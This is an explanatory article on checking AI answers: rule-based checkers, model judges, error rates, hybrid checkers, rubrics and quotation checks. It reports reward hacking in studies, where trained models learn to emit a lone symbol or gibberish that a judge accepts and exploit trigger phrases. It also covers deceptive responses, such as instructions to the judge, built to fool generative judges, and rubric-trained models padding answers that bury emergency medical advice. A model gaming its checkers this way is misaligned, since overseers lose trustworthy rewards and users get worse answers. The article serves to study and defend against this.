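A certificate requires a precise definition of a right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. A fair summary, unlike a greatest common divisor, has no such definition. If a developer defined a fair summary as one that mentions every heading, a program could certify that a summary met that definition, but the summary might still be unfair.

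The proof also has to follow from the question and from premises everyone accepts. A model can't prove from logic alone when a company's chief executive resigned. It can attach a newspaper article, and a program can confirm that the article contains the date, but not that the article is right. For a forecast, such as whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow, no source can confirm the answer yet.

Some questions have precise answers but no certificate short enough to be useful. Certifying that something exists is usually easier than certifying that it doesn't. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of their points, and a list that matches the points proves it. To prove that two graphs are not isomorphic, Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023), in *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*, had to design a certificate that records the steps of a search.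 Similarly, a 1,000 km delivery route through 60 towns proves that a driver can visit them all in that distance, but not that there is no shorter route. A checker that can question the model may get further with such problems than one that receives a fixed certificate.

Finally, someone has to be able to write the certificate, which used to be the main obstacle for formal proofs. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formal proofs have therefore become practical for many more mathematical questions.

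Proofs that take less work don't help much with a question such as whether to accept a job offer, because the answer depends on facts about the employer, on forecasts and on what the person values. A model could still certify part of its advice, such as the calculation of after-tax salary, provided the person has checked the tax rules and figures that go into it.

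## Rule-based checkers compared with model judges

Most answers have no certificate, so a checker has to compare them with an answer key. Answer slots and required formats simplify this comparison by limiting what a model may write. The alternative is to let the model write freely and build a checker that is better at reading the result, like handwriting recognition for paper forms.

Such a reader needs equivalence checking, which is deciding whether an answer means the same as the one in the key even if it looks different. A rule-based checker uses fixed rules, such as string matching or symbolic comparison. A model judge is a language model that reads both answers and gives a verdict.

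### How a rule compares 1/2 with 0.5

A rule-based checker usually begins by normalising both answers, for example by removing spaces and typesetting commands that affect only their appearance. Suppose the key has 1/2 and a model writes 0.5. One of the checkers that Xin (2026) examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* makes up to three comparisons:

1. It compares the two strings. "1/2" and "0.5" differ, so it continues.
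2. It converts both to numbers and accepts the answer if they differ by no more than 0.01%. Both are 0.5, so it accepts.
3. If the answers aren't plain numbers, as with x(x + 1) and x² + x, it uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal.

The tolerance in the second step allows for rounding, so that 0.33333 matches 1/3. But it also makes the checker accept 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin found that this checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers in the study rejected all the off-by-one answers. A test on AIME problems would not reveal this fault, because AIME answers don't exceed 999.

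Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle. The key has π/4 and the model answered 45°, the same angle in degrees, but the rule-based checker rejected it. A programmer can add a rule for angles and another for "3 hours" and "180 minutes", but nobody can anticipate every case.

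### How a model judge decides

A model judge receives the answer from the key, the answer to be checked and often the question. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues told the judge to compare the two answers, explain step by step whether they are equivalent, and finish with a 1 or a 0 in a box. In the angle example, a small DeepSeek model multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and accepted the answer, without anyone having to write a rule about degrees.

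The judge must still put its verdict in an answer slot, so the constraint moves from the model under test to the judge. This is easier to manage because developers choose the judge and can train it to use the slot.

Model judges differ in how they reach a verdict, and the difference matters in training. A generative judge writes text, usually reasoning, before giving its verdict, while a discriminative judge gives only the verdict, as a label or a score.

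### The errors each kind makes

Rules for maths answers mostly err by rejecting. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, with GPT-4o providing the correct verdicts. In maths, about 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were right. The table shows the percentage of right answers that they rejected:

| Rule-based checker | Maths, average of four datasets | General science |
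|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 14 | 65 |
| Qwen-Math | 8 | 42 |
| Hugging Face's Math-Verify | 7 | 53 |

General science answers are harder to check with rules because they are more varied. The rules also rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, probably because strong models solve problems whose answers are more complicated.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, but only for rejected answers. Of about 226,000 responses to maths problems that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were right. This isn't a false rejection rate, because it leaves out the right answers that the rule accepted. An answer counted as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such cases found only one mistake. The most common causes of wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation,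 such as an interval in the key and an inequality in the response.

Xin measured how sensitive checkers are to small changes by rewriting 4,990 answers in ways that can't change their meaning. Every rejection was therefore a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of them, both settings of the Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

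Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. In Math-Verify's default setting, 93.0% involved spaces and punctuation. For example, Math-Verify accepted one half but rejected one half followed by a full stop. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so Xin's percentages measure how fragile the checkers are rather than how often they fail in practice.

The checker with three comparisons gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, usually because it couldn't parse them, and accepted all the rest. The missing verdicts could serve as a reject zone, unless a program records them as wrong answers.

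Model judges tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, their rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. Their model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

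Some judges even accept replies that contain no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report average false acceptance rates for such replies of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models are old, and the best current ones may do better, but in these tests size alone didn't reliably prevent false acceptances.

### One number for both kinds of error

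A common way to combine the two error rates is J, also known as Youden's index:

- J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts everything has a J of 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. For the MATH-500 figures:

- rule: J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896
- judge: J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502

J is also the factor by which random errors shrink the training signal in RLVR. With the judge, a right answer earns the reward 83.8% of the time and a wrong one 33.6% of the time. The difference is 50.2 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect checker.

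The rule's lead depends on the answers and on the particular rule. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several checkers on 750 responses to maths problems whose answers are hard to compare. J follows from their error rates, which are in percent:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule in VERL | 89.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
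| Math-Verify library | 61.4 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| VERL's version of Math-Verify | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.68 |
| Small generative judge | 50.5 | 6.3 | 0.43 |
| Scoring model, threshold 1 | 8.3 | 46.4 | 0.45 |
| Scoring model, threshold 7 | 37.6 | 18.1 | 0.44 |

AceMath-7B-RM, the model in the last two rows, scores each response, and the researchers choose the minimum score for acceptance. Raising this threshold, like requiring darker marks on a ballot, reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. J hardly changes between the two thresholds, although the model accepts nearly half of the wrong answers at the lower threshold and less than a fifth at the higher one.

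In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the same scoring model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot. A checker's error rate can therefore change with the set of answers it checks.

### Why J doesn't settle the matter

J predicts the effect of errors well only if they are random, meaning that their likelihood depends only on whether the response is right. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case mathematically. They found that the model improves if J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect checker, and gets worse if J is negative.

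Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, and its training collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

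More training may not make up for random errors either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments on two small Qwen models in which accuracy still suffered even when the models generated many more responses per question. False rejections and false acceptances aren't equally harmful, even at the same J. When Rad and colleagues set J to 0.3 in code training, the model scored 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

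The larger danger is false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Suppose a checker's only mistake is accepting wrong responses that contain a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong responses contain the phrase, J is 0.99, which is better than the rule's J on MATH-500.

Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a question, 3 right and 13 wrong. About one such group in eight will include a wrong response with the phrase. In that group, the checker accepts four responses, and each gets a weight of about +1.7. Training then reinforces the phrase as strongly as each of the three right responses. On hard questions with no right responses, only responses with the phrase earn a reward. If every wrong response eventually contains it, the false acceptance rate is 100% and J is 0.

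*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* uses controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks to compare random checker errors with false acceptances that depend on a feature of the response. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker accepted any response containing a particular trigger word, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. With another trigger, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it didn't earn enough reward.

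Consistent false rejections do much less harm in these experiments, about as much as random errors. Models can also learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model began answering in Chinese. Another learned to put its answers in a box because Math-Verify required it. A strict rule can teach a model the required format, although the model loses some useful training signal while it learns.

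A model doesn't always learn to exploit a checker that consistently accepts the same wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied software tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. In that experiment, the incomplete tests raised the reward without improving results on separate problems. But the false acceptances didn't become more common over 800 training steps, so the model had apparently not learned to produce them.

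### When training exploits a judge

Huang and colleagues compared checkers in training runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and regularly had GPT-4o check a sample of its responses to see whether the reward still reflected correctness.

One of their judges was a small generative model they had trained to compare answers. The training seemed to make it a better judge. On a fixed set of hard cases, it accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

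But after about 450 training iterations, the rewards from this judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the answers fell. The model had learned to write a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The best version from this run scored 55.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a model trained with the rule alone. On a second training set, the scores were 55.5% with the trained judge and 58.7% with the rule.

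The researchers then tested the judges with 13 kinds of deceptive response, including empty symbols, instructions to the judge and confident statements that the answer was correct. One kind fooled a small generative maths model 77.9% of the time. In the main results, no kind fooled xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge, more than 1.1% of the time. When they used xVerify in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

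Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a deceptive response can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes before its verdict, whereas a discriminative judge writes no reasoning. Second, a discriminative judge's training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the training result comes from one discriminative judge, and a more capable model might have found that judge's weaknesses.

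A judge that isn't exploited in one training run may still be exploitable. The untrained version of the small generative judge accepted more than 20% of several kinds of deceptive response, yet the model in training never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training wasn't capable enough to find the weakness.

A newer experiment gives more direct evidence because it could measure correctness exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses decision rules written as code, so a program can check both a decision and the reasons for it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on rewards from a less exact, lenient checker, while the exact checker scored every response in the background. In every repetition, the model ended up with a lower true score than one trained on exact rewards, significantly so in most. A second lenient checker did even more damage.

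### A small judge for benchmark answers

Model judges can be small. The one that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained to compare answers with the key has 210 million parameters. It is an encoder, a type of language model that reads text but doesn't write any, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

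The small judge gave the correct verdict on 93.9% of maths answers, compared with 87.3% for the rule. For answers taken from a passage, the judge was correct on 89.2% and the rule on 73.0%. The small judge did about as well as general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size.

The judge also worked without a required format. A version trained on free-form responses correctly judged 97.6% of multiple-choice answers and 93.5% of maths answers written in free form, almost the same as the original version on formatted ones. This is good evidence that benchmarks with short answers can often do without an answer slot. But the study covers only English questions with clear right answers, and it tests the judge as a way to score models, not as a source of training rewards.

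A judge with a numerical output could also have a reject zone. It might accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.1 and pass the rest to a larger judge or a person. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that moving the single threshold over a wide range hardly changed the judge's accuracy, which suggests that few answers score near the middle. If so, few answers would need a second check, but the reject zone would miss errors where the judge's score is close to 0 or 1.

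### Calling the judge only when the rule refuses

Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a hybrid checker can accept every answer the rules accept and send only the rest to a model judge. This avoids most of the judge's computation when the rules accept most answers. It also accepts some right answers that a judge alone would have rejected.

But the hybrid inherits the judge's false acceptances. Take the MATH-500 figures and assume that the two checkers make their errors independently:

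- false rejections: 10.4% × 16.2% = 1.7%
- false acceptances: 33.6%
- J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.017 = 0.647

This hybrid does better than the judge alone but worse than the rule alone, which scores 0.896. The judge recovers 8.7% of the right answers (10.4% minus 1.7%), so it would have to accept less than 8.7% of the wrong ones for the hybrid to beat the rule. The judges in successful hybrids probably did better than that on the answers they received.

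Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained for the task. A model trained with this combination scored 57.3% on maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with Math-Verify alone, but training took 25.7% longer. Xu and colleagues used a judge of the same size that they had trained for the task. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from this trained judge at 2.6 to 2.8 points, for 6% more time per training step, and note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

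Part of the gain comes from questions that would otherwise teach the model nothing. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule marked every response wrong on about half of the questions, while language models did so on only 35%. On the 15% that made up the difference, the rule had rejected every right response, so all the weights were zero.

A judge can also correct the rule's errors on average without checking every answer. Cai and colleagues send a small judge a sample of the answers the rule rejects, estimate how often the rule rejects right answers, and adjust the training accordingly. The sample is about 10% of the rejected answers, according to Gupta and Joshi, and the gain over the rule alone was 1.2 to 2.8 points. This is like hand-counting a few ballots to check a scanner, except that the judge also makes mistakes.

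Tao and colleagues limit the damage in another way, by using their scoring model only to rank responses within the group the rule has accepted and within the group it has rejected. For example, with a range of 0.1 on either side, a rejected response gets between −0.1 and 0.1 and an accepted one between 0.9 and 1.1. The scoring model can't lift a rejected response above an accepted one, but a nearly right response can still earn more than one that is far off. On hard-to-check maths, this approach scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the rule alone and 54.6 for the scoring model alone.

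### Do good judges make rigid formats unnecessary?

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) make the best case for replacing rigid formats. They argue that developers favour numbers and multiple-choice options because programs can check them easily, while scientists often need equations, matrices or sets. In these answers, even renaming a variable can make a rule fail.

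Researchers collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and two people agreed on the correct verdict. The people sided with o3 in 94.05% of them. Math-Verify had accepted 93 of the answers, of which 88 were wrong, so its acceptances also become less trustworthy when answers are complex. The researchers deliberately sampled disagreements in both directions, so these figures don't show how often either checker errs overall.

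They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different checkers. Its average score across several benchmarks was 13.31 before training, and the table shows the scores afterwards:

| Checker used in training | Mostly numbers and simple answers | Equations, matrices and other complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (Math-Verify) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| Small trained judge | 29.93 | 9.54 |
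| Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

For complex answers, a strong judge was essential. The small judge left the model worse than it had been before training, even though that judge had agreed with people in 82.74% of the disputed cases, so a fairly good result on a fixed test did not guarantee useful training. For simple answers, the choice of checker changed the result by less than two points. At least in this experiment, constraining the answers let a free, simple rule do nearly as well as a strong judge.

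The case for model judges is strongest in evaluation, where the model under test usually gets no feedback from the judge and so can't learn to exploit its weaknesses. In training, the model adjusts to millions of the judge's decisions, and a rare false acceptance can become its normal behaviour. Developers can fix a known weakness, but others may remain. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training the judges further on deceptive responses prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused. A new search still found responses that the improved judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

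Adding model judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

A more careful approach treats acceptance and rejection differently. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong answers. The paper treats an accepted answer only as one the checker has failed to refute.

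Maths rules have the opposite strength, since they are usually right when they accept an answer but not when they refuse one. A developer could therefore accept simple answers that the rule accepts, reject answers that both the rule and the model judge refuse, and put the rest in a reject zone for a stronger judge or a person to decide. With the MATH-500 figures and the same assumption of independence, about 9 of 100 right answers and 34 of 100 wrong answers would fall in that zone. If the first judge accepted only 2% of wrong answers, the zone would contain about 11 answers in total.

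## Splitting a long answer into small checkable items

A rule or a model judge can compare a short answer with a key, but a policy memo or a reply to a worried patient has no single right version. The main way to give such work the structure of a mark form is to replace the hard question of whether the answer is good with many small yes-or-no questions. These can come from a list of criteria that an expert writes in advance. They can also be about individual factual claims that the model ties to a source, or individual calculations in its working.

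### A rubric is a form that the judge fills in

A rubric is a list of separate criteria against which a checker scores a long answer. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has a rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to develop it. Scoring one conversation takes four steps:

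1. Physicians write criteria for that conversation and give each one a number of points. Criteria for things the reply should avoid have negative points.
2. The model under test writes its reply in free text.
3. A model judge decides, for each criterion, whether the reply meets it.
4. A program adds up the points and divides them by the most that the reply could have earned.

Exam takers fill in the bubbles themselves, but with a rubric, the writer answers freely and the judge fills in the bubbles. Step 4 is as simple as scoring an exam. Step 3 is harder because the judge has to find the relevant passage in a long reply and decide whether it is close enough to the criterion.

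Physicians do much of the judging in advance, as examiners do when they prepare an answer key. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to tell the parents of a feverish newborn to seek care today. A physician has already decided that this is the right advice, so the judge only has to check whether the reply gives it. But a criterion such as "all doses are correct" requires the judge to know the right doses.

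*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, screened 388 candidate benchmarks and ran eight models on the eight it shortlisted. It dropped HealthBench in November 2026 because the scores no longer separated the models well enough. It kept HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases in which clinicians consult the model. On that benchmark, the ten models that ranked highest in the project's overall index all scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. One advantage of scoring by item is that it shows this difference, which a single total would have hidden.

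### Claims tied to exact quotations

A model can also split up its own answer by attaching the exact words of a source to every factual claim. The check then works as follows:

1. The model writes the claim, the quotation and the name of the document, each in its own field.
2. A program searches the document for the quotation.
3. A model judge or a person reads the claim next to the quotation and decides whether the quotation supports it.

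The program's search catches invented quotations without needing to understand the text. It works only with exact words, because it can't find a paraphrase. The program should ignore differences in line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks, or it will reject genuine quotations, much as Math-Verify rejected one half followed by a full stop. Requiring a minimum length for quotations also helps, because a fragment such as "a large increase" could come from almost any report.

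Checking a claim against a quotation takes less work than checking it from scratch, because the reader compares two short texts instead of searching the web. But an exact quotation can still mislead if the model left out a qualification in the next sentence of the source, so the reader should also see the surrounding paragraph.

The source can also be wrong. A memo could claim that 1,289 voters in Weston County left Chip Neiman's contest blank, and quote the official summary of the first count exactly. The program would find the figure and a judge would probably accept the claim, even though the scanner had missed votes on misprinted ballots.

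A program can also list every sentence that contains a number or date but no quotation, and send those sentences to a person. It can't find relevant facts that are missing from the answer.

### Checking calculations while the model writes

Some statements need no source because a computer can work out whether they are true. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check the equations in a model's working while the model is still writing:

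1. A program watches the text and picks out each equation as the model completes it. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
2. It skips definitions, and equations whose two sides contain different variables, because these often state a condition to solve rather than a fact to check.
3. Algebra software evaluates both sides, with sample numbers in place of any variables, and compares the results.
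4. If the two sides differ, the program stops the model and deletes whatever came after the faulty line. It adds a short note that the line is wrong, usually with the two values, and lets the model continue.

The note contains no solution, so the model has to fix the step itself. The program intervenes at most three times per question. If the software can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, the model continues without interruption. This resembles the lenient setting on the IBM 1231, which let doubtful marks through.

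Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem:

| Model | Right without checks (%) | Right with checks (%) | Answers interrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1 |

The checks were cheap. Each took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the answers became 6–7% longer.

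The checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers models gave without intervention, depending on the model. With intervention, 21% to 51% of those flagged answers were correct. These figures look much better than the overall gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. One reason is that a model's answers vary between attempts, so some wrong answers would have been correct on another attempt even without intervention.

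The checker also flags answers that turn out to be right. Only 37.6% of the larger Qwen model's unchecked answers were wrong, but the checker found violations in at least 53%. At least 15 in every 100 answers were therefore flagged but right, either because the model later corrected its mistake or because the alarm was false. Interrupting such an answer cannot improve its result and could make it wrong.

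A fairer measure compares accuracy on all flagged answers with and without intervention. For the larger Qwen model, this accuracy was 10.2 points higher with intervention. About 54% of the model's answers were flagged, so they added about 5.5 points to its overall accuracy, which is nearly the whole gain. Accuracy on the unflagged answers hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from problems the model solved on some attempts but not others, so the checks mainly help a model avoid slips in work it can already do.

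The checker tests each equation on its own, without comparing it to the question. If a model misreads "15% of 240" as "15% of 204", it may write 15 × 204 / 100 = 30.6. The equation is true, so it passes the check, but the answer is wrong. A poor strategy or a false assumption can pass the check in the same way.

Elimelech and colleagues compare their approach with chip design, where engineers add circuits solely to make a chip easier to test. They suggest training models to write out intermediate claims that a program can evaluate with little compute, even when the model doesn't need them to reach the answer. Like a mark form, this would constrain the writer to make checking easier, but it would constrain the working instead of the final answer.

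### Small checks that a model writes

An equation is true or false whatever the task, so one checker can serve for many problems. Other tasks need checks of their own, and writing them by hand is slow. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, have a language model write them:

1. The developers collect outputs from a model and label each one right or wrong.
2. A language model writes several sets of small functions in Python, a programming language. Each function tests one property and returns true or false.
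3. A program runs each set on the labelled outputs and records its false acceptances and false rejections.
4. A language model acting as a critic reads examples of both errors and describes the loopholes and the checks that are too strict. Another call to the model then revises the set.
5. The program chooses the most promising set for the next revision, with a penalty for every extra function, and stops after 20 rounds.

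The finished sets contain one to six functions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the checks accept most of the right outputs and few of the wrong ones. On AIME problems, the revisions raised F1 from 38.8 to 80.1 when GPT-5.4 wrote the checks. On a benchmark of function calls, they raised it from 30.1 to 85.1.

Those scores overstate how well the checks work, because the same labelled outputs had guided the revisions. When the finished checks were applied to a different model's answers to the same problems, the AIME checks still scored 74.8, but the function-call checks fell to 49.7, the same score as the unrevised set.

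The method's final set for AIME has three checks. One rejects a response that gives several different final answers, the equivalent of a double mark on a form. Another looks for signs of unfinished or repetitive reasoning, and one of its rules rejects any response that contains the word "try" twelve times or more. That rule may work as a rough signal in testing, but a model in training could satisfy it by using another word. The third compares the final answer with a reference answer, so it works only if something else supplies the right one.

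The functions also depend on a language model to first extract fields from the output, such as the final answer or the list of equations. If the model extracts the wrong number, the functions will test that number, however reliable their code is.

The checks can also help during writing. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before answering, its accuracy on a benchmark of detailed instructions rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Such instructions often concern wording or layout, where a failed check shows exactly what to fix.

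### Sorting the items in a one-page memo

Most real tasks mix items that code can check with items that it can't. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a system that sorts them automatically. A language model breaks the user's instruction into separate requirements and records how they combine, for example that the text must meet A and either B or C. The model writes a short program to check a requirement such as containing a keyword, and a question for a model judge to check one such as having a positive tone. If a program still crashes after three repair attempts, the judge checks that requirement instead. A logic solver then combines the results and identifies the requirement that failed.

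Suppose a town council asks a model for a one-page memo on opening the library on Sundays, and supplies a budget, a visitor survey and a letter offering a grant. The memo recommends opening every Sunday from now on. Four staff working five hours at £30 an hour would cost £600 per Sunday, or £31,200 a year, and the grant of £35,000 would cover this. In the survey, 61% of respondents said they would visit on Sundays. The council could split the check like this:

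| Item | Checker | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The memo has at most 400 words | Program | Count them |
| It has sections for the recommendation, the cost and the evidence | Program | Search for the headings |
| 4 × 5 × £30 × 52 = £31,200 | Program | Redo the sum |
| Every quotation appears in one of the three documents | Program | Search for the exact words |
| Each quotation supports the claim beside it | Model judge | Compare the two texts |
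| The memo gives a fair account of at least one alternative | Model judge | Read that passage |
| Four staff are enough to run the library safely | Person | Ask the library manager |
| Sunday opening is a better use of the money than other services | Person | Councillors decide |

A required layout lets a program do more of the checking. If the model lists its claims with a quotation and a document name for each, the program doesn't need a language model to find them. If the model writes the cost as a formula, the program can redo the sum without interpreting a paragraph. People still have to make the judgements about staffing and priorities, because these depend on facts and values that the three documents don't contain.

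### How often rubric judges get an item wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reliably language models decide single rubric items. They took responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions and compared each judge with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The table gives the errors as percentages of all verdicts:

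| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges wrongly accepted items more often than they wrongly rejected them, as model judges tend to do with short answers. The percentages here are shares of all items, so they aren't comparable with the false acceptance rates for short answers, which are shares of the wrong answers only. If half of the science items were unmet, for example, GPT-4o-mini's 19.8% would mean that it accepted about 40% of the unmet items.

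The three stronger models are also fallible, though they agreed with human experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. That standard isn't very high. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score in only 52.6% of cases. Splitting an answer into items shows what people disagree about but doesn't remove the disagreement.

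Judges also differ more on hard items than on average ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed items. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where tossing a coin would score 50%.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why judges had wrongly accepted items during training, and grouped 53,447 cases by cause:

- In 36.0% of them, the item had several requirements and the response met only some.
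- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response had left unstated.
- In 29.4%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific point.

A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. Rubric writers can prevent many errors in the largest group by putting one requirement in each item. Judges that compare a claim with a quotation probably make the other errors too, since a passage on the right topic can look like support.

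Training a model on a weak judge's scores makes the judge's errors more common. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubric scores and regularly checked the items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these items early in training and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

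### A better judge doesn't repair a poor rubric

Even with the stronger judge, training on rubrics made the answers worse in important ways. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three strong models to compare the trained model's medical answers with its answers from before training. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they compared whole answers without it.

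On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges using the rubric could have applied every item correctly and still missed these losses, because few items covered them.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether statements were true or unsuitable material was left out. A grader could therefore check most items by reading the response, without having to judge it. Although an expert can list ten facts that a good answer should mention, nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

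This evidence is limited because the judges without a rubric were also language models, each setting had a single training run, and the link between the kind of item and the decline is a correlation. But the result fits the way the reward works, since a longer answer has more chances to meet an item and loses little reward for the extra length.

The person who writes the rubric also needs to know what a good answer looks like. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, while one trained on rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9.

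### How the items add up

The usual way to combine items is to add up their points, which lets easy items make up for a serious failure. Take a rubric for the question "My baby has a fever". Advising the parents to seek care today earns 10 points, and five smaller items, such as asking the baby's age, earn 3 points each. One reply gives the crucial advice and asks the age:

- (10 + 3) / 25 = 52%

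Another omits the crucial advice but meets all five smaller items:

- (5 × 3) / 25 = 60%

Adding up scores for separate items can give the more dangerous reply the higher total, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this effect in training. After a small Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics scored this way, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to test whether a reply gets the main decision right. Its replies also became four times as long, and in one emergency the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

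Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change their score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone didn't explain the fall. The paper also tested the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming another medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

One remedy is to group related items and give points only if a reply meets every item in the group. In the fever example, the crucial advice and the question about age could form a group worth 13 points, and the other four items a group worth 12. The reply with the crucial advice still gets 13/25, or 52%, but the other reply now gets 12/25, or 48%.

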